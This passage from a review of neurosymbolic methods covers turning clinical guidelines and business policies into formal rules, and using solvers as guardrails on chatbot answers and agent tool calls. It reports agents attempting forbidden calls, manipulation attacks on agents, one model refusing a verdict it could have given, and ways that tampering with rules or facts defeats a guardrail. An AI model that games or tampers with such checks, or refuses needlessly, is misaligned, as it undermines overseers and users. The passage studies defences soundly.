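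The rules and the doctor's plan did not match in a fifth of cases, and the comparison cannot show why. In any given case, the patient's facts may have been extracted wrongly, the keyword program may have misread the plan, or the doctor may have had a good reason to depart from the guideline.

The comparison was also less even than "matched inputs" suggests. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the rules, which the researchers then reviewed. The model compared with those rules was apparently Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The result is a good argument for having a strong model write the rules once if a hospital must run a small model on its own computers. It provides little evidence about how well GPT-6 Astra would handle nine ordered conditions, though that model would probably make few mistakes.

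The rules also needed good inputs. Agreement fell from 79.9% to 67.0% when the system had to work out the cancer stage itself. It fell to 24.7% when the same rules received a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the model. A calculator that applied the official staging rules raised the share of exactly correct stages from 8% to 27%. Many of the remaining staging errors did not change the scenario, because the scenario rules use only a few broad divisions between stages.

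Lu and colleagues therefore divide the work. A model reads the record and fills in fixed fields, code calculates the stage and chooses the scenario, and the model writes a plan using only that scenario's part of the guideline. When the model chose the scenario instead, agreement with the doctors' plans fell by 4.7 points. Giving the model all nine parts of the guideline lowered agreement by 15.7 points, so narrowing the text mattered more than using code to do it.

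The paper's other two tests use constructed cases. For the first, *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to turn guidelines into decision trees and write a patient case for each path. With Qwen3-8B as the model, the rules reached 96% agreement, against 84% for the best alternative. But Lu and colleagues compiled their rules from the same trees, so the score mainly measures how well the model read the cases. The second test uses multiple-choice questions from *MedGUIDE* (2025). There the rules often left several options open and led by less than half a point, but they needed only two model calls per case, against about 21 for a system of cooperating agents.

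Reasoning also had mixed effects in Chen, Jiang and colleagues' own tests. The "thinking" versions of two Qwen3 models followed the guideline's sequence of steps less closely than the ordinary versions, but reached the right outcome equally often or slightly more often. Having to ask for facts hurt performance far more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 75% of outcomes right when given a full description of the patient, but 45% when it had to obtain the facts by asking questions.

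### Training a model on the rules

Shen and colleagues use their functions to train a model, which then answers without running any rules. They feed invented patients into each function and use its outputs as the correct answers. In about half of the examples, one fact about the patient changes and the model has to predict how the recommendation changes.

This training raised the average score of Qwen3.5-9B on four medical tests from 53.3% to 58.8%. Training on the raw text of the guidelines lowered it to 48.5%, and using CPGPrompt lowered it to 40.2%. The largest gains were 8.7 points on published case reports and 6.9 points on exam questions. Shen and colleagues chose their training recipe by its scores on those two tests, so these gains are somewhat inflated. The gains were 3.6 and 3.0 points on the other two tests, which use real hospital records. All four tests measure general medical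 knowledge or diagnosis, so they provide no direct evidence that the model follows guidelines more faithfully.

### Missing measurements

A medical record seldom contains every fact a rule needs. Treating an unrecorded finding as normal is the clinical version of the closed-world assumption. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tests a safer method on six common risk scores. A model labels each finding as present, absent or unknown, and code calculates the lowest and highest scores still possible.

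The HEART score for chest pain, for instance, counts 0 to 3 points as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. If a patient has two points and nobody has recorded troponin, a blood marker of heart damage worth up to two more, the total could be from 2 to 4. The risk could therefore be low or moderate, so the program prompts for the troponin result. If the patient had no other points, the risk would be low whatever the troponin level, and the program would not prompt for it.

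This method chose the right risk category in 99.4% of 1,200 constructed emergency cases and asked about half as many questions as a program that requested every missing fact. Treating missing findings as normal cut accuracy to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a category. Claude Opus 5.5, working without the code, did equally well (99.6%) when the simulated clinician answered perfectly. When the clinician was unreliable, Claude scored 83.5% and the code scored 87.0%.

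Vera Zúñiga also examined 584 published reports of real patients. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category, and only 13% did for the HEART score. Models can be too cautious as well. In an example from *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 declined to give a verdict because one item was missing, even though no value of that item could have changed the answer.

Lu and colleagues' rules have a similar weakness. If nobody has tested a metastatic tumour for driver mutations, the code assigns the patient by default to a scenario for tumours without them. The model that writes the plan may have information that the result is missing, but by then the code has already chosen the wrong part of the guideline for some patients.

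### Two guidelines, one patient

Two sensible guidelines can give opposite advice for a patient with two conditions. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, looked for such conflicts in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. One rule recommends the drugs for people with type 2 diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function. Another excludes people whose low blood pressure causes symptoms. Both rules apply to a patient with all three problems.

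Z3 checks whether the conditions of two rules, C₁ and C₂, can be true of the same patient. Xie and Du call a pair of rules a "local conflict" if both conditions can be true of the same patient, neither condition implies the other, and the rules' actions are opposed. They found 2,442 local conflicts, compared with 115 conflicts in which one rule covers a subgroup of the other's patients and 37 in which both cover exactly the same patients. By these counts, about 94% of the conflicts are local, though the paper's text gives 90.6%.

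The total exaggerates how much the guidelines disagree. One warning about low blood pressure conflicts with every rule that recommends the drugs for an overlapping group of patients, and a doctor would normally read the warning as an exception to all of them. Many of the conflicting pairs probably need only a statement of which rule takes priority. The 37 direct contradictions are more serious. In one pair, one rule is to continue the drugs in patients on dialysis and the other is to stop them.

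Xie and Du report that their automated system detected conflicts with an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5. However, experts made the answer key by correcting the system's own output, so the key may omit conflicts that the system missed. The study compared rules with each other and used no patient records.

### "Consider" and other vague terms

An expert who checked 565 of Xie and Du's generated rules found that 80.1% exactly matched the source. More than half of the errors came from lost context, such as a heading showing that a passage applied only to people with diabetes. Nine errors concerned the strength or direction of the advice, including "should be considered" translated as "recommend". If a hospital used such a rule to audit its doctors, a doctor who reasonably decided against an optional treatment would appear to have broken the guideline. The NICE translation avoids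 this problem by keeping separate predicates for "offer" and "consider".

Other vague terms cannot be computed at all. Abioye and colleagues converted flowcharts for five NHS cancer pathways into Clinical Quality Language and used a model to audit each box. The audit flagged 544 problems, including subjective terms, missing thresholds and urgency shown only by colour. When a condition cannot be computed, the system replaces it with `false` and marks it for review. This lets the code compile, and the paper's 100% compilation rate includes such placeholders. But a patient follows a route only if every condition along it is true. A single placeholder therefore blocks the route for every patient until a clinician replaces it, which makes `false` a less safe value than "unknown".

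### Updates that leave old advice in place

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that guidelines can go out of date between revisions that are years apart, and that thresholds differ between countries. Clinical rules therefore need the same date and jurisdiction labels as legal ones. A revision may also add an option without contradicting anything. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from American guidance on thyroid cancer, whose first version for 2025 added that some patients with invasive or fast-growing disease may do best if they start with radiotherapy or drug treatment. Rules written from the previous version would still be consistent, so a solver would not detect that they were out of date.

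Language models do not reliably make such updates even when they have the new text. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 real guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but fully incorporated the revision in only 77.9%. The other 22.1% includes minor omissions as well as dangerous ones. The test involved no patients, and another language model scored the answers.

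Qwen3-4B, the model that Zeng and colleagues studied in most detail, kept outdated content most often when a revision changed only the strength of a recommendation. It did so in 10.7% of these cases, compared with 3.0% when the revision added something new. A model that updates a rule base could similarly leave "recommend" in an axiom after the guideline has weakened it to "consider". Rebuilding the affected rules from the new edition and withdrawing all the old ones is safer than having a model patch them, though clinicians then have more rules to review.

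## Formal rules as guardrails for AI systems

In the systems described so far, the rule base decides a person's case. It can also act as a guardrail, checking another AI system's answer before it reaches a customer or its action before it takes effect. For example, if an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that she can have a refund, a solver can check that statement against the airline's formalised refund policy. If the chatbot can issue refunds itself, the same rules can determine whether the payment goes through.

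A guardrail can reject whatever it cannot confirm, which is easier than deciding every case. But it will also reject some good answers and legitimate actions, so a test needs to measure both the violations and the useful work that the guardrail prevents.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Most of the work happens in advance. A language model translates a company's policy document, piece by piece, into rules for an SMT solver, and the system merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Optionally, experts then vet the result by reading the rules in structured English, running test questions and following up warnings about contradictions.

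When a chatbot produces an answer, the service checks it in four steps.

1. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises, P, and a conclusion, C, using the policy's vocabulary.
2. A solver compares the translations. The confidence score for "if P then C" is the share of translations that imply it without contradicting P.
3. By default, all three must agree. If they don't, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous.
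4. If they agree, the solver tests the claim against the formal policy, M. The finding is "valid" if M and P entail C, "invalid" if they contradict C, and "satisfiable" if they do neither. If M contradicts P itself, the finding is "impossible".

In the paper's example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and everyone pays 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Without credits, she can't afford it, since the total is (50 × 0.75 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75. However, visitors can buy credits for 60 cents each that count as a dollar, although using them caps the discount at 25%. With 15 credits, the visit costs $35.34. The solver found this option and returned "satisfiable", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid. Strictly,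 the chatbot's answer is wrong, because she can choose to buy credits, but the formal policy treats that choice as an unknown fact.

### What "99% sound" means

The paper reports soundness above 99%, using its own definition of the word:

soundness = 1 − (answers wrongly approved ÷ all answers checked)

The researchers ran each of the test's 563 question-and-answer pairs three times, for 1,689 checks. Of these, 1,131 were of valid answers and 558 were of invalid ones. The service approved an invalid answer in 10 checks, or 0.6% of all 1,689, so soundness was 99.4%.

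A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention. The service confirmed only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers (14.9%). The table compares the service with simpler checkers. The last column, calculated from the published counts, matters most to a customer reading an approved answer.

| Checker | Soundness | Valid answers confirmed | Approvals that were wrong |
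|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations that must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| One translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |

Requiring agreement roughly halved the number of approvals but made each approval only slightly more reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without formal logic, confirmed almost four times as many valid answers, and chance could explain the small difference in wrong approvals. The better argument for the service is that a person can inspect the translation and list of rules that come with each approval.

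Nobody had vetted the formal policies in this test, which probably lowered the scores. In a smaller test on an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours refining the policy, which raised the number of confirmed answers from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. Only about a third of the test questions were new to the people who refined it, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

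An and colleagues argue that an unconfirmed answer is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the customer to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service rated "valid" from 9% to 46%. The revised answers may still be wrong, because only the service's own ratings support them.

### Why the guarantee stops at the formal policy

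The solver tests the answer against the formal policy, M, and never against the source document. The three run-time translations all put the *answer* into M's vocabulary, so their agreement is no evidence that M is faithful to that document.

The airline's policy illustrates the risk. It begins by denying refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and much later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation encoded both provisions but gave neither priority. When a test answer involved such a passenger, the two rules clashed, and the service returned "impossible" and identified the conflicting rules. If the translation had missed the exception, the rules would not have clashed, and the service would have approved an answer telling the passenger that she had no claim.

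The guarantee also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The finding might be "valid" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service only reports its findings, and the customer's software has to decide whether to block the answer, rewrite it or ask a question.

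In June 2026 AWS added a way to refine a policy automatically until it passes the customer's tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This should save work, but it could make the policy worse on new cases, just as repairing tax-form programs to fit sample returns sometimes made them worse on new returns.

Agreement among several translations of the *rule* would be more relevant, but it is still weak evidence. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce several translations of each of 64 safety rules for cloud computing. For 44 rules, all the translations were equivalent. For five of the other 20, the most common translation was too weak. In a separate example, a rule requires every method in a web interface to have logging turned on. Four of the ten translations meant "if there are any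 methods, they all have logging", and three also required at least one method to exist. An interface with no configured methods passes the more common version, although the intended rule treats it as a violation.

Acar and Goldweber instead arrange the translations from strictest to weakest. The system starts with the strictest and moves to a weaker one only if the language model judges that the additional cases it allows still comply with the original rule. If the model wrongly rejects those cases, the guardrail is too strict, which is usually the safer mistake. The method chose a safe rule in all 20 cases, though two were stricter than necessary. In a larger set of 152 rules, a partial check found at least three choices that were too weak. The published accuracy figures do not cover the 44 rules with unanimous translations, so we don't know how often every translation contained the same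 mistake.

### Rules for agents' actions

An AI agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that, for example, cancel a ticket or order a medicine. A guardrail can check each call before it runs, but only if someone has written rules precise enough to check it against.

Researchers who test agents rarely supply such rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 25 of them for agents with a specialised job. Twenty of the 25 state no verifiable rules that apply across all tasks. Of these, eleven have no policy, and five have only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. One has rules for individual tasks, and three were unclear. Companies may well have better rules, but researchers studying guardrails have little realistic material.

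Hong and colleagues then examined 126 requirements for three kinds of agent. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), nearly all with simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Many of the others were open-textured. For example, an airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code cannot easily determine what counts as asking.

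They wrote checks for most of the enforceable requirements and compared agents with and without them.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrail | Task success, no guardrail | Task success, with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

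The guardrail necessarily reduced violations to zero, because the same checks defined and blocked them. More interestingly, task success did not fall, and the airline gains could be due to chance. A blocked call returned an explanation, which probably helped the agent find a permitted alternative.

People had written those checks by hand. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to translate the same medical policy into Cedar, a language for access rules, and added some technical rules from the earlier project's software. They then replayed recordings of the agents' work. On ordinary tasks, which were not designed to provoke violations, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. The paper presents this as better coverage of the policy, and some of the blocks were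 probably justified, but blocking almost every change is not much different from banning changes. The study also did not measure useful work, and replaying recordings gave the agents no chance to correct themselves.

### ShieldAgent

Checking hundreds of rules before every action is slow. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a system for agents that use websites, which retrieves only the rules attached to the proposed action. GPT-4o first extracts rules from policy documents and rewrites them in a logic that can express the order of events. The system then groups related rules and links each group to the actions it mentions. When an agent tries to delete data, for instance, ShieldAgent fetches the groups linked to deletion, uses models and other tools to decide whether each predicate is true, and checks whether the rules are satisfied.

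Looking up rules by action avoids the unreliable similarity search that a question in ordinary language requires, but it depends on a person or program having linked every relevant rule to the right action. Each rule has a learned weight, because some extracted rules are inaccurate or less important. An action can therefore pass despite breaking a low-weight rule, so the final decision does not prove that the action complies with every rule.

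On recordings of safe and unsafe behaviour, ShieldAgent was about 91% accurate, identified 90% of the broken rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe recordings. Having GPT-4o check every rule in turn was about 82% accurate and took more than twice as long. When ShieldAgent supervised a working agent, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a site for software projects, and from 68% to 81% on a maps site. These figures count only successful tasks, so they don't show whether supervision made the agent complete fewer tasks.

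### LEANGUARD

LEANGUARD, described by Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, checks tool calls against rules written in Lean. The agent proposes an ordinary call, and the software intercepts it. A separate program reads the relevant facts from the company's own database and from a log of earlier actions. The call goes ahead only if this formula is true:

allow ↔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ no errors

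The program allows a call only if at least one permission p applies, every relevant requirement r is met, and no prohibition f applies. If a fact is missing or malformed, the program records an error and blocks the call. This protects against missing data but not missing rules. A missing requirement or prohibition can only let more calls through, much as a missing exclusion produced a false grant in the student benefit, whereas a missing permission can only block more calls.

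Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the program's decisions always match a separate mathematical definition of the policy language. The proof does not cover the translation of the policy, which a language model drafted and people corrected.

The LEANGUARD tests covered five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks. Without LEANGUARD, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 runs. With it they carried out none, again by construction. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LEANGUARD simply refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also returned the broken rule and a hint. The overall fall to 70.9% could be due to chance, but in retail tasks success dropped by eight points. One retail rule, stricter than the shop's real policy, stopped 158 calls across the two guarded versions, which may explain part of that drop.

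In a second test, someone tried to manipulate the agent into causing harm. LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attempts from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the test allowed the agents to read records but not change them, so they could not make bookings or trades. In telecommunications, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, task success stayed at about 75% while successful attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In the attacks that still succeeded, the harm was in the text of the agent's reply, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

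### A proposal for financial rules

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a similar check for agents that trade or lend. Aristotle, an AI system for mathematics, would translate a firm's policies into Lean in advance. The software would then turn each proposed action into a mathematical claim that the action complies, and the action would go ahead only if Lean verified a proof of that claim.

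The paper promises "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" but does not measure the effect on violations or useful work. Its figure of five microseconds per check comes from AWS's tests of Cedar. A proof can also be correct but based on a misreading of the rule. The paper's sample policy, "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital," might limit each trade or the day's total. If it limits each trade, an agent with $10 million available could make five trades of $500,000, using a quarter of the capital, and Lean would approve all five.

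The first phase of the plan is the most useful because it would provide the missing measurement of how accurate the translation is. The system would run alongside human compliance reviewers without blocking anything, and the firm would compare the system's decisions with the reviewers'.

### Who may write the rules and the facts

A guardrail is only as reliable as the source of its rules and facts. Anyone who can change the rules or the facts can change the verdict without touching the solver, and the resulting proof will still be correct. Rashie therefore identifies the translation step as the main weak point of the proposed system.

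In a retrieval-based system, anyone who can add documents may in effect be able to write rules. The risk is greatest when the system formalises text on the spot, with no time for review. An organisation that formalises text in advance can accept documents only from the official publisher and require someone other than the translator to approve each axiom. The supervised agent should have no write access to the rule base or the log of its own actions.

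Each axiom should be stored with a link to its source passage and a record of who or what translated it and who approved it. Mondl and colleagues label every rule with its source, and AWS links extracted rules to statements in the document and saves each deployed policy as an immutable version. These records let a reviewer trace a suspicious rule to its source and withdraw every rule from that source.

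A digital signature lets the program confirm that the rules it loads are the ones the approver signed. The signature should cover the whole rule base, because if each rule had its own signature, someone could delete a prohibition and the remaining signatures would still be valid. The program also has to check that the version is current, since last year's rule base still has a valid signature. A valid signature does not show that the rules match the regulations, and the 900 incorrect rules in Colorado's benefits system could all have been in a validly signed rule base.

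Facts need the same care, and each predicate should have a designated source. The table gives examples for an online shop.

| Fact | Source the guardrail should accept | Source it should not accept |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to this customer | The shop's database | The agent's own statement |
| The customer agreed to an exchange | A confirmation screen that the agent cannot operate | Text in an email or on a web page |
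| The shop has not already refunded the order | The payment log | The agent's memory of the conversation |

LEANGUARD follows this approach. Text that a tool returns never counts as evidence, and a customer's approval is valid once, for the exact action shown on the confirmation screen. In the experiments, though, another language model simulated that screen, and its mistakes sometimes created false records of consent. Amazon's service checks whatever text it receives, with no such separation. AWS warns that the service does not protect against manipulated input and recommends a separate filter.

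A genuine record can be the wrong one for a rule. Robodebt's income figures came from real tax records but covered the wrong period. Whoever assigns a source to a predicate therefore has to check whether the record measures what the rule depends on and who can alter it.
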